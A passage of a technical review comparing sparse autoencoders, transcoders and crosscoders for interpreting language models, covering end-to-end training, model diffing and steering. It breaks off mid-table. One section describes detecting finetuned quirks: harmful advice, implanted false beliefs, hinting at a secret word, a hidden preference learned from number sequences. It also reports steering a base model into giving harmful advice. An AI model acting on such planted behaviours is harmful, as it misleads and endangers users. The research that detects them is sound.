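The losses don't match exactly, and the comparison at layer 10 favors the downstream SAE, but the gap is too large for this to explain. At equal L0 on layer 6, both kinds of end-to-end SAE increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. They also used fewer distinct latents over the whole dataset. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but training the local SAE on twice as much text or giving it a larger dictionary hardly helped.

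Part of the advantage may be specific to the L1 penalty, which falls when activations shrink as well as when fewer of them are nonzero. An end-to-end SAE can shrink its output with little effect on the network's final output, because normalisation largely undoes the change, whereas shrinking a local SAE's output increases its squared error.

As expected, the pure end-to-end SAE did much worse at reproducing the activity of later layers. The downstream SAE did almost as well as the local one, and at layer 6 it used about half as many active latents. Adding the downstream term gave up little of the sparsity gain and removed most of the evidence of an unusual path.

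### Are the latents as easy to explain?

Braun and colleagues scored about 200 random latents per SAE by simulation. They compared only the local and downstream SAEs:

| Layer | Downstream minus local, at similar L0 | Downstream minus local, at similar loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| 6 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Only the 0.08 and the 0.10 are statistically significant. The downstream SAE has about half as many active latents at similar loss, and sparser SAEs tend to get better explanation scores. The training objective therefore seems to affect the scores only by allowing a sparser dictionary at the same loss. The test used only passages where each latent was strongly active, so it gives little evidence about weak activations.

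Local SAEs had more groups of latents with similar decoder vectors than downstream SAEs did. In one such group, the local SAE had separate latents for "led by", "stop by", "killed by" and "Directed by", while the downstream SAE's latents were active on "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts. The network's predictions may not depend much on these finer distinctions.

Two local SAEs trained from different random starts learned similar latents, as did two downstream SAEs, but two pure end-to-end SAEs did not. Many different sets of latents can apparently produce the same predictions, so a low KL divergence is weak evidence that any one set is the one the network uses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* measures this effect for transcoders in a four-layer language model, using the mean-max cosine similarity between two training runs. For PLTs, the similarity was 0.81 with local training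 and 0.44 with end-to-end training; for CLTs, it was 0.61 and 0.35.

More generally, an SAE can reconstruct well without learning reproducible latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that training on 5 million tokens gave much of the reconstruction quality of training on 500 million, but latents became reliably reproducible only with more training.

### A short finetune instead

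Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

MSE is the squared error at the SAE's own layer. The factor $\alpha$ is recalculated for every batch and treated as a constant within it. If the squared error is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.004, $\alpha$ is 50 and the total is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2$, the same as before the finetune. Any sparsity penalty therefore keeps its relative weight, and nobody has to tune a new constant.

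The finetune cut the loss increase by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents. With 20, it did worse and had not finished converging. It took about half as long as full end-to-end training. The difference can be much larger when researchers train several SAEs on one layer, because ordinary training can run the network once, only up to that layer, and reuse the activations for every SAE. End-to-end training needs a forward pass through the whole network and a backward pass for each SAE. Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, these passes take up to 48 times as much compute as in ordinary training.

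A little training may be enough because, as Karvonen concludes, SAEs trained on squared error share a simple mistake that several methods can correct. A correction to the SAE's weights with only two independent directions gave more than half of the benefit. A small linear map after the SAE gave about 60% of it, but adding the map to an already finetuned SAE gave almost no further benefit. If Karvonen is right, the finetune probably adjusts existing latents more than it finds new ones.

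Full end-to-end training seems to change more. Despite similar losses, the SAEs trained this way scored notably lower on several SAEBench tasks, including one that tests whether researchers can change a single fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others. Karvonen suspects that the order of the text caused the lower scores, since end-to-end training can't shuffle individual activations. He also considers it possible that the latents are closer to the network's real computation but harder to read. The scores don't show which explanation is right. The finetuned SAEs improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

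### Transcoders that correct one another

Training transcoders for several layers at once on the final output creates a further problem, because each can learn to compensate for the others' errors. If the first transcoder always writes 2 too little in some direction, the second can learn to add the missing 2. Their combined output is then correct, but the second writes 2 too much when it is given the network's real activations.

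The end-to-end PLTs in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* behaved like this. The researchers trained some on the network's original activations and others with errors carried over between layers, and each kind did badly in the other's setting. These are the loss increases with all four MLPs replaced:

| Setting in training | Tested on original activations | Tested with errors carried over |
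|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Errors carried over | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

CLTs showed the same pattern. In intruder detection, the end-to-end transcoders also scored below the paper's proposed method, while locally trained ones scored about the same as it.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, used a loss that discourages compensation. They trained a transcoder at each of the 28 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce how finetuning for reasoning had changed the MLPs. Besides the KL divergence and the squared error at every layer, they added a "bridging" loss. They ran the real model's activations at some layer through the remaining layers of the replacement model, then did the reverse, and penalised wrong predictions in both cases.

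With this loss, replacing only some of the layers always gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all of them, so the later transcoders don't seem to depend on errors from earlier ones. Without it, the squared error stayed low, but the KL divergence after partial replacement rose substantially. Matching activations at every layer was not enough to make the layers interchangeable. However, Hu and colleagues reconstruct only the difference between two models, which they found far easier than reconstructing whole MLPs.

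### Closer predictions without a better graph

Karvonen expected a lower KL divergence to help circuit analysis but didn't test this. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by finetuning a set of skip PLTs for GPT-2 in much the same way. They patched in all the transcoders at once and minimized the KL divergence plus the reconstruction errors of all layers.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
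| Reconstruction error, average over layers | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

After finetuning, the predictions were much closer to the original ones, but the replacement score fell by 0.018. This score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than errors. The drop may be noise, since it comes from one finetune, but one would expect the score to rise if KL divergence measured the quality of a graph.

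One possible reason is that errors can cancel in the predictions but not in the replacement score. In an invented example, latents contribute 8 to an output, and two reconstruction errors at different layers contribute −1 each. The replacement model leaves out the errors, so its output is wrong by 2. If finetuning flips the sign of one error, the two contributions cancel and the replacement model's output is exactly right. But the graph counts absolute values, so errors still make up $2/10$ of the influence, and the squared error is also unchanged. Nobody has checked whether this happened in GPT-2.

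KL divergence is the right measure for running the replacement model in place of the network. It can mislead when tracing a circuit, because the graph adds the reconstruction errors back in and a researcher needs to know how much of the influence passes through them.

The result also depends on how Lindsey and colleagues balanced the two losses. They scaled the KL divergence to equal the summed reconstruction errors, so it gets more weight as the predictions improve. With 12 layers averaging 0.226, the errors add up to about 2.7, and the weight would be about 8 at a KL divergence of 0.33 and about 14 at 0.20. They say that they may have needed more weight on squared error to preserve the original behaviour, or a different approach such as an end-to-end squared-error loss. They did not pursue either, and they tested only skip transcoders, whose linear maps may already pass errors from layer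 to layer.

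## How do crosscoders compare, across layers and across models?

Because each latent covers several layers, a crosscoder needs far fewer latents than separate SAEs to describe a whole network, but it takes more compute to train to the same loss. Two kinds of mistake may not show up in its reconstruction scores. A latent that seems to span eight layers may depend on only one or two of them, and when a crosscoder is used to compare two models, a latent that seems to belong to one model may exist in both.

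### The crosscoder loss

Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, compute each latent's activation from all the layers together and give every layer its own decoder. With $a^l$ for the activations at layer $l$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^l\,a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W_{\text{dec}}^l\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^l$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert a^l - \hat{a}^l\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^l\rVert$$

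The first term adds up the squared errors of all layers. The second is an L1 penalty that multiplies each latent's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors. Shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match therefore doesn't lower the penalty. To compare two models, researchers use the same loss with a sum over models instead of layers.

The penalty adds the lengths separately, whereas the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) penalty uses their joint length. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it makes the loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the sum also produces latents that write almost entirely to one of two models, while the joint length does not.

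Unlike a CLT latent, a latent in an ordinary crosscoder reads every layer, including those after the ones it mainly writes to, and reconstructs the activations it reads. It can show that a concept is present in layers 5 to 12, for example, but not how the network computed it. For circuit analysis, Lindsey and colleagues preferred "causal" versions, in which each latent reads a single layer and writes either to that layer and later ones or just to later ones.

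### One crosscoder against 18 sparse autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. There are two fair ways to compare them, and the crosscoder does better than the SAEs in only one.

The crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than SAEs with the same total number of latents. But each of its latents needs an encoder and a decoder vector for every layer. A crosscoder with 100,000 latents takes about as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 100,000 latents each, which have 1.8 million in total. At large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

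The crosscoder's clearest advantage was in describing the whole model at once. When Lindsey and colleagues added up the active latents of all 18 SAEs, the crosscoder had a far better combination of squared error and L0 than the SAEs. Merging duplicate SAE latents after training is an alternative, but the researchers expect this to be difficult, partly because SAE training is random.

They also tried to reduce compute by limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed fairly evenly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no window size gave most of the benefit for little compute. A causal version, in which each latent read one layer and reconstructed the residual stream from that layer on, used training compute slightly more efficiently than the ordinary crosscoder but needed three to four times as many latents.

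They didn't test interpretability systematically. Their impression was that crosscoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents.

### Do the latents really span layers?

Most of the latents in that crosscoder had long decoder vectors in several layers, usually longest in one layer and shorter in those on either side. The vectors' directions also drifted from layer to layer. Decoder vectors only show which layers' activations a latent helps reconstruct, so these results don't by themselves establish that the latents represent concepts shared across layers.

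Demou and colleagues tested what the latents depend on. For a latent $i$ with activation $z_i$, they set the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero and measured the relative change in the activation, averaged over text. Calling this change $S_i^{l}$, they define functional coherence as

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_l S_i^{l}}{\max_l S_i^{l}}$$

This ratio is 1 if the latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on eight layers. Norm coherence is the same ratio calculated from the lengths of the decoder vectors.

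Suppose a latent has an activation of 8, and three layers contribute 6, 1 and 1 to it. Removing each contribution in turn lowers the activation by 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%, so functional coherence is $1/0.75 \approx 1.3$. If the latent writes a vector of the same length to all three layers, norm coherence is 3.

For crosscoders on eight layers of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. Demou and colleagues consider this a failure to learn cross-layer features. That conclusion seems too strong, because the residual stream carries much of the same information through many layers. An encoder can detect "Copenhagen" from the layer where the signal is clearest and ignore the others, and the latent may still describe every layer correctly. A CLT latent would have a functional coherence of 1 by design.

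Their proposed fix, the fmxcoder, changes the crosscoder in two ways. The first is factorisation. An ordinary crosscoder learns separate encoder and decoder weights for every layer. In an fmxcoder, each weight comes from the product of three small matrices, one for the latent, one for the layer and one for the position in the activation vector:

$$E_{j,i,l} = \text{Tr}\big(G^{(1)}_j\, G^{(2)}_i\, G^{(3)}_l\big)$$

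Here $E_{j,i,l}$ is the encoder weight from position $j$ of layer $l$ to latent $i$, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. All latents share the matrix $G^{(3)}_l$ for a layer, and all layers share the matrix $G^{(2)}_i$ for a latent, so an update in one layer also affects the others. The second change is masking, which gives each layer's input a 5% chance of being set to zero during training. The fmxcoder must still reconstruct that layer, so a latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked.

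### High explained variance, weak probing

Demou and colleagues compared the two versions of the fmxcoder with ordinary crosscoders and per-layer SAEs. The crosscoders had 16,384 latents and the same number of parameters as the fmxcoders. Probing F1 measures how accurately latents classify text by known properties, such as topic or language, averaged over six tasks.

| Network | Dictionary | Explained variance | Cosine similarity | Probing F1 |
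|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | SAE | 0.926 | 0.962 | 65.7 |
| | Crosscoder | 0.870 | 0.935 | 67.6 |
| | fmxcoder, no masking | 0.936 | 0.968 | 78.3 |
| | fmxcoder, 5% masking | 0.933 | 0.967 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | SAE | 0.992 | 0.936 | 65.0 |
| | Crosscoder | 0.986 | 0.870 | 47.4 |
| | fmxcoder, no masking | 0.992 | 0.928 | 74.3 |
| | fmxcoder, 5% masking | 0.991 | 0.926 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | SAE | 0.978 | 0.929 | 64.6 |
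| | Crosscoder | 0.969 | 0.898 | 47.0 |
| | fmxcoder, no masking | 0.978 | 0.927 | 78.4 |
| | fmxcoder, 5% masking | 0.977 | 0.925 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.870 | 0.922 | 64.8 |
| | Crosscoder | 0.781 | 0.874 | 51.2 |
| | fmxcoder, no masking | 0.863 | 0.923 | 81.9 |
| | fmxcoder, 5% masking | 0.861 | 0.922 | 73.0 |

On Pythia-410M, the ordinary crosscoder explains 98.6% of the variance, which sounds excellent, but its F1 is only 47.4, almost 18 points below the SAE's. Cosine similarity gives some warning, at 0.870 compared with 0.936. If a reconstruction has a cosine of 0.87 with its target, it misses at least

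$$1 - 0.87^2 \approx 0.24$$

of the target's squared length. This is hard to square with an overall error of 1.4% unless a few very long activation vectors make up most of the variance. The crosscoder probably reconstructs those well and ordinary tokens much less well.

A dictionary's cosine similarity doesn't always predict its probing score. The fmxcoder without masking and the SAE have nearly the same cosine similarity on every network, but the fmxcoder's probing F1 is 9 to 17 points higher. On GPT-2, the ordinary crosscoder has the worst reconstruction of the four dictionaries but a slightly higher probing score than the SAE, which is an exception to the paper's general claim that ordinary crosscoders don't reach the SAE's score.

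The crosscoder's weaker reconstruction is consistent with the 18-layer comparison. If each SAE also had 16,384 latents, as the shared training settings imply, the SAEs had eight times as many latents in total as the crosscoder. That roughly matches the earlier study's comparison at equal compute, in which the SAEs also reconstructed better.

Functional coherence can't explain the probing gains either. On Pythia-410M, factorisation alone left coherence at about 2, and adding masking doubled it. But masking lowered probing F1 by 5 to 9 points on the four networks. The factorised dictionary without masking was therefore the best for probing, even though its latents still depended on only about two layers each.

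Latents that depend on many layers do seem to be more abstract. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma, the latents with the highest functional coherence included one for verbs of advocacy ("lobbying", "campaigned", "pleaded") and one for US states and cities. The lowest included detectors for digits and closing brackets. GPT-4o-mini, asked to sort the latents, found many more with a shared meaning in the masked fmxcoders than in ordinary crosscoders:

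| Network | Crosscoder, latents with a shared meaning | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 | 2,045 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 3,319 |

These counts don't include SAEs, and they don't separate the effect of masking from that of factorisation, because the researchers report no counts for the unmasked version. Demou and colleagues warn that cheap judges such as GPT-4o-mini aren't always reliable at making this distinction, and that every result comes from a single training run.

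### How much do the latents interact?

Even latents that span layers and have clear meanings may explain little of the computation between layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this with an idea from compact proofs. One can always prove how well a network performs on a dataset by running it on every text, but a good explanation of the network should allow a shorter proof, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length.

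To build such a proof from a crosscoder, the researchers take the latents' reconstruction before an MLP, run it through the MLP, and compare the result with the latents' reconstruction afterward. The proof would be short if they could compute the MLP's response to each latent separately and add up the results, but they can't because the neurons are nonlinear. For example, if two latents contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a ReLU neuron, the separate outputs are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The neuron's combined input is 1, so its actual output is 1.

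The researchers therefore keep only the latent with the largest contribution at each neuron, which they call dominant, and count the others as interactions. For neuron $k$, dominant latent $i$ and another latent $j$ with activation $u_j$ and decoder vector $d_j$, the interaction is proportional to

$$I_k(i,j) \propto \lVert w_k^{\text{out}}\rVert \cdot \big|u_j\,(W_{\text{in}}\,d_j)_k\big|$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the residual stream to the neurons and $w_k^{\text{out}}$ is the vector that neuron $k$ writes. Interactions are low when one latent accounts for most of each neuron's input. If three latents contribute 3, 1 and 1, the dominant one has a share of 60%.

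In an ordinary crosscoder on a 33-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, the dominant latent's average share was 30%. Adding a training penalty on the contributions of all other latents raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

They also removed all but the dominant latent at each neuron of the second layer. With a moderate penalty, the crosscoder kept 63% of the loss recovered by its full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. Two crosscoders with nearly the same reconstruction error can thus differ greatly in how simply they describe an MLP.

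Reconstruction error can also rise only modestly when loss recovered falls sharply. A stronger penalty raised the dominant share to 80% and increased reconstruction error by only about 20%, but it halved the loss recovered in the second layer.

Despite these differences, explanation scores were similar. GPT-4o described the latents and then judged whether new examples fit the descriptions. For the strongly penalised crosscoder, it correctly accepted 88% of the active examples and rejected 92% of the inactive ones, compared with 90% and 91% for the ordinary crosscoder. The active examples were among those that activated each latent most strongly, so the test could have missed a change in weak activations.

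Pythia models showed a similar trade-off between reconstruction and the dominant share, but interpretability was tested only on the small story model. The measure covers MLPs but not attention or normalisation. For a whole network, the errors are still too large for the proof to establish anything useful about its performance.

### Which latents belong to one model?

Most finetuning changes a model only a little, so studying the changes may be easier than studying the whole model. A crosscoder trained on a base model and its finetuned version gives each latent two decoder vectors. If one is close to zero, the latent appears to be specific to the other model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write this as a score between 0 and 1:

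$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

A latent counts as chat-only if its score is above 0.9, base-only if it is below 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, a latent whose decoder vector has length 1 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model scores 0.975, so it is chat-only.

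Lindsey and colleagues found three distinct groups of latents when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 of the million latents were specific to each model. The researchers could not readily recognise a meaning in most of these.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of them responded to unrelated things. They suspect the cause is competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit, when positive, is twice as large. A latent for one model therefore has to be active more often to be worth including. In artificial data, the effect appeared with 1,024 latents for 700 true concepts but not with 4,096 latents for 450.

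To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to be shared, giving each one the same decoder vector for both models and a penalty only 10% to 20% as large as the other latents'. The shared latents captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the model-specific latents then had a single clear meaning.

### False cases from the L1 penalty

A latent can have a clear meaning and still be wrongly labelled chat-only. Minder and colleagues identify two ways the L1 penalty causes this mislabelling.

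The first, complete shrinkage, happens when a concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and its concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's. With a penalty weight of 0.4, each decoder vector's length $w$ minimises $(c - w)^2 + 0.4\,w$, where $c$ is the true length. The solution is $w = c - 0.2$, or zero if that is negative. The chat vector shrinks to 0.8 and the base vector to 0, so the latent looks chat-only.

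The second, latent decoupling, happens when both models contain the concept but the crosscoder represents it with different latents in each. One shared latent that writes vectors of length 1 to both models has a penalty of 2 per unit of activation. Two separate latents, one for each model, have the same total penalty, $1 + 1 = 2$, so the L1 penalty doesn't favour the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with identical directions.

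BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It doesn't directly penalize the length of decoder vectors, and it limits how many latents can be active, so two separate latents use up two places where a shared one would use one.

To check, the researchers developed latent scaling. They take the chat decoder vector of a supposedly chat-only latent and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

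$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \lVert \beta\, f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. In the shrinkage example, the chat vector has length 0.8, so the two multiples are $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and $1/0.8 = 1.25$. The ratio is 0.2, which correctly shows that the concept is a fifth as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

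Fitting the latent separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error distinguishes the two problems. The concept is in the base model's error if the latent is shrunken, because nothing reconstructs it, and in the base model's reconstruction if the latent is decoupled, because other latents supply it. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

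They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, both with an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, many more than the BatchTopK crosscoder, but most of them failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. To compare equal numbers, they took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$. More of these passed than of the L1 latents at every threshold they tried. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ correlated with the error ratio (0.87) and the reconstruction ratio (0.73).

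### The same information with different labels

The L1 crosscoder contained no less information about the chat model than the other crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, switched all the latents to their chat decoder vectors, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With either crosscoder, this closed 59% of the gap in KL divergence between the base activations and the real chat activations. Over the first few tokens of a response, where the two models differ most, it closed 78%.

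The two crosscoders differed when tested with only some of their latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with the higher $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ closed 50% of the gap over those first tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the other half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead brought them close to the BatchTopK result. The two crosscoders would get equal scores if each were judged on its whole dictionary, but ranking latents by decoder length identifies the ones that close more of the gap only in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

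The false cases among the L1 latents were also harder to explain, as the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had clearly lower detection scores. The BatchTopK latents had similar scores regardless of how much they were affected. One BatchTopK latent responds to questions about personal experiences and feelings. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Other BatchTopK latents respond to false statements by the user or to particular reasons for refusing a request.

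The crosscoders still missed a lot of information about the chat model's behaviour. Over full responses, their reconstruction errors contained at least as much of it as their latents did. Minder and colleagues also point out that latent scaling might work with other kinds of dictionary, in which case a crosscoder may not be needed to find chat-specific concepts.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) combines BatchTopK with the forced sharing of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues to compare an ordinary small model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, and the mixture-of-experts model had significantly fewer latents of its own than the ordinary model.

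### Does reconstruction predict success at finding a known change?

Chat training changes a model broadly, but finetuning on a narrow topic may change only a few directions that are rarely active. A crosscoder can omit these with almost no loss in reconstruction. If a new direction is active on one token in a thousand and accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens, omitting it lowers explained variance by about 0.005 percentage points.

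Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss on the difference between the two models. They reserve 20% of the latents for what the models share and use the rest, $z_\Delta$, to predict the difference between the finetuned activations $b$ and the base activations $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

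Here $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ contain each model's decoder vectors for the non-shared latents. The full loss is the usual reconstruction loss and sparsity term plus 0.005 times $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$.

Suppose the base activations are $(3, 1)$ and the finetuned ones $(3, 2)$. A shared latent that writes $(3, 1.5)$ to both models has a total squared error of 0.5, about 2% of the activations' squared length. But the difference between the models is $(0, 1)$, and the shared latent predicts none of it, so $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$ is 1. Only a non-shared latent that writes more to one model than to the other can reduce $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$.

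The researchers also chose training text that brings out the differences between the two models. They had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the finetuned model another 100,000, then ran all the answers through both models.

They tested the method on ten models that other researchers had finetuned to have a known quirk. Six gave harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Two treated a false claim as true, one about baking and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One gave hints about the secret word "gold" without revealing it. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

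For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents that wrote most strongly to the finetuned model relative to the base model. They counted a success if a latent's strongest examples matched the quirk and if adding or subtracting its decoder vector changed the behaviour accordingly. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with forced sharing on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with $k = 400$ on four. For the BatchTopK crosscoder with $k = 200$, the paper lists five successes in one place but gives the total as four in another.

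The paper gives explained variance for eight of the ten. The table combines these percentages with the successes, using the longer list for $k = 200$:

| Known change | Delta-Crosscoder | Forced sharing | BatchTopK, $k$ = 200 | BatchTopK, $k$ = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, Llama (three models) | 80.1 to 80.5, found | 80.1, missed | 79.3, missed | 81.6, missed |
| Harmful sports advice, Qwen | 80.1, found | 80.1, found | 79.7, found | 80.1, found |
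| Preference for cats, Qwen | 76.2, found | 80.1, found | 79.3, found | 80.1, missed |
| Secret word, Gemma | 76.2, found | 75.4, found | 74.2, found | 79.3, found |
| False baking claim, Llama | 72.7, found | 72.7, missed | 69.5, missed | 77.7, missed |
| False claim about a vote, Llama | 72.3, found | 73.0, found | 69.5, missed | 77.7, missed |

Reconstruction quality didn't predict whether a crosscoder found the changes. The crosscoder with $k = 400$ had the highest or joint highest explained variance in every row, as expected with more active latents, but it missed most of the changes. On the model that prefers cats, Delta-Crosscoder had the lowest explained variance of the four and still found the change. Small differences in the table mean little, because all the original figures are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the evaluation rounded them to the coarse number format used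 in training.

The number of dead latents was also a poor predictor of success. On the same model, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents were dead, compared with under 10% for forced sharing and for $k = 200$, yet all three succeeded.

A crosscoder designed to find differences between models might also report differences that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked for this by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. They measured the relative length of each latent's decoder vectors, where 0.5 means the two are equally long, and all the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, though a single pair of identical models is an easy test.

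The ten successes also warrant some caution. The researchers evaluated their own method, and by default they included the finetuning data in its training, though they found similar latents in two cases where they left that data out. The preference for cats was a weak success, because changing the latent had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about animals.

Several of these latents also steered the base model. Adding the decoder vector of a harmful-advice latent, for example, made it give harmful advice, which it normally didn't do. The base model could therefore already act on this direction, even though the crosscoder marked the latent as specific to finetuning. Minder and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work, where a crosscoder doesn't show whether finetuning created a concept or an old concept became active in new situations.

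## Which dictionaries serve best for finding, detecting and steering concepts?

Researchers use dictionaries to find concepts they hadn't thought of, to detect concepts they have already chosen, and to change a network's behaviour. An SAE on the residual stream can capture more concepts than a transcoder, which makes it the natural choice for all three uses. Tests of detection found no consistent difference between transcoders and SAEs on MLP outputs. Few studies compare steering across dictionary types, and explanation scores only weakly predict how well a dictionary steers.

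### The encoder detects, the decoder steers

To detect a concept, a researcher checks whether a chosen latent is active, which depends only on the encoder. To steer, the researcher adds the latent's decoder vector to the network's activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) calls the encoder the detective part and the decoder the generative part, and doesn't expect encoder vectors to be clean representations of concepts.

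A small example shows why. Suppose a concept of strength $c$ adds $c\,(1,0)$ to the activations, and an unrelated signal of strength $s$ adds $s\,(1,1)$. The activations are then $(c+s,\,s)$, and the encoder vector $(1,-1)$ detects the concept perfectly:

$$(1,-1)\cdot(c+s,\;s) = c$$

The right vector for steering is $(1,0)$. Adding the encoder vector instead would also lower the second number, which is unrelated to the concept.

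To find unknown concepts, researchers usually read the passages that activate each latent, so this use also starts with the encoder. *Position* (2025) argues that discovery is what SAEs are good for. According to the paper, the positive published results come from discovering concepts nobody had specified, such as what predicts engagement with news headlines, while the negative ones come from acting on known concepts, where prompting and finetuning both steer better than SAEs. This is plausible because someone who knows the concept can collect examples and train a classifier or a steering direction on them directly. *Steering LLMs?* disputes part of this argument, claiming that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

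### What each dictionary can reach

A residual-stream SAE is trained to reconstruct everything accumulated at one point in the network, including what attention brought in from other tokens. A transcoder's encoder also reads the residual stream, just before the MLP, but it learns latents only for what helps predict that MLP's output.

Suppose attention in layer 8 copies a speaker's name to the current token, and nothing uses the name until attention in layer 12. A residual-stream SAE at layer 10 needs a latent for the speaker, but the transcoders in between don't need one if the name doesn't affect their MLPs' outputs. A researcher who lists concepts from transcoders alone could therefore miss the speaker.

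Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues describe, lets researchers choose between these views. It has SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every Gemma 3 layer, and transcoders with and without skip connections for every MLP. It also includes a crosscoder over four layers of each model, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models.

Residual-stream SAEs have a wider reach, but McDougall and colleagues found that they consistently increased the network's loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs did, at roughly comparable reconstruction error.

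Paulo and colleagues warn of another drawback, duplication. Residual-stream SAEs on neighbouring layers learn very similar latents, whereas Balagansky and others found that SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn separate ones.

McDougall and colleagues ran into this duplication when they built multi-layer dictionaries out of latents from single-layer SAEs. Their first selection included latents from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They then went through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, excluded the most similar latent in each later SAE. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector.

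Duplication matters much less to someone who needs only one layer than to someone who wants to cover the whole network, because one SAE in the middle of the network covers whatever has accumulated there. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream dictionaries on a few selected layers for finding latents connected to a behavioural trait, for example to steer with them. It suggests about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people.

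### Detecting a chosen concept

Sparse probing tests detection by training a simple classifier on a few latents, for tasks such as recognising the sentiment or language of a text. Paulo and colleagues ran the SAEBench version on the dictionaries from their comparison of explanation scores and loss. They describe the results for SAEs and skip transcoders as similar, with a small lead for skip transcoders in later layers. The averages below cover the layers with a score for both kinds:

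| Network | SAE on MLP outputs | Skip transcoder | Layers where the skip transcoder scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
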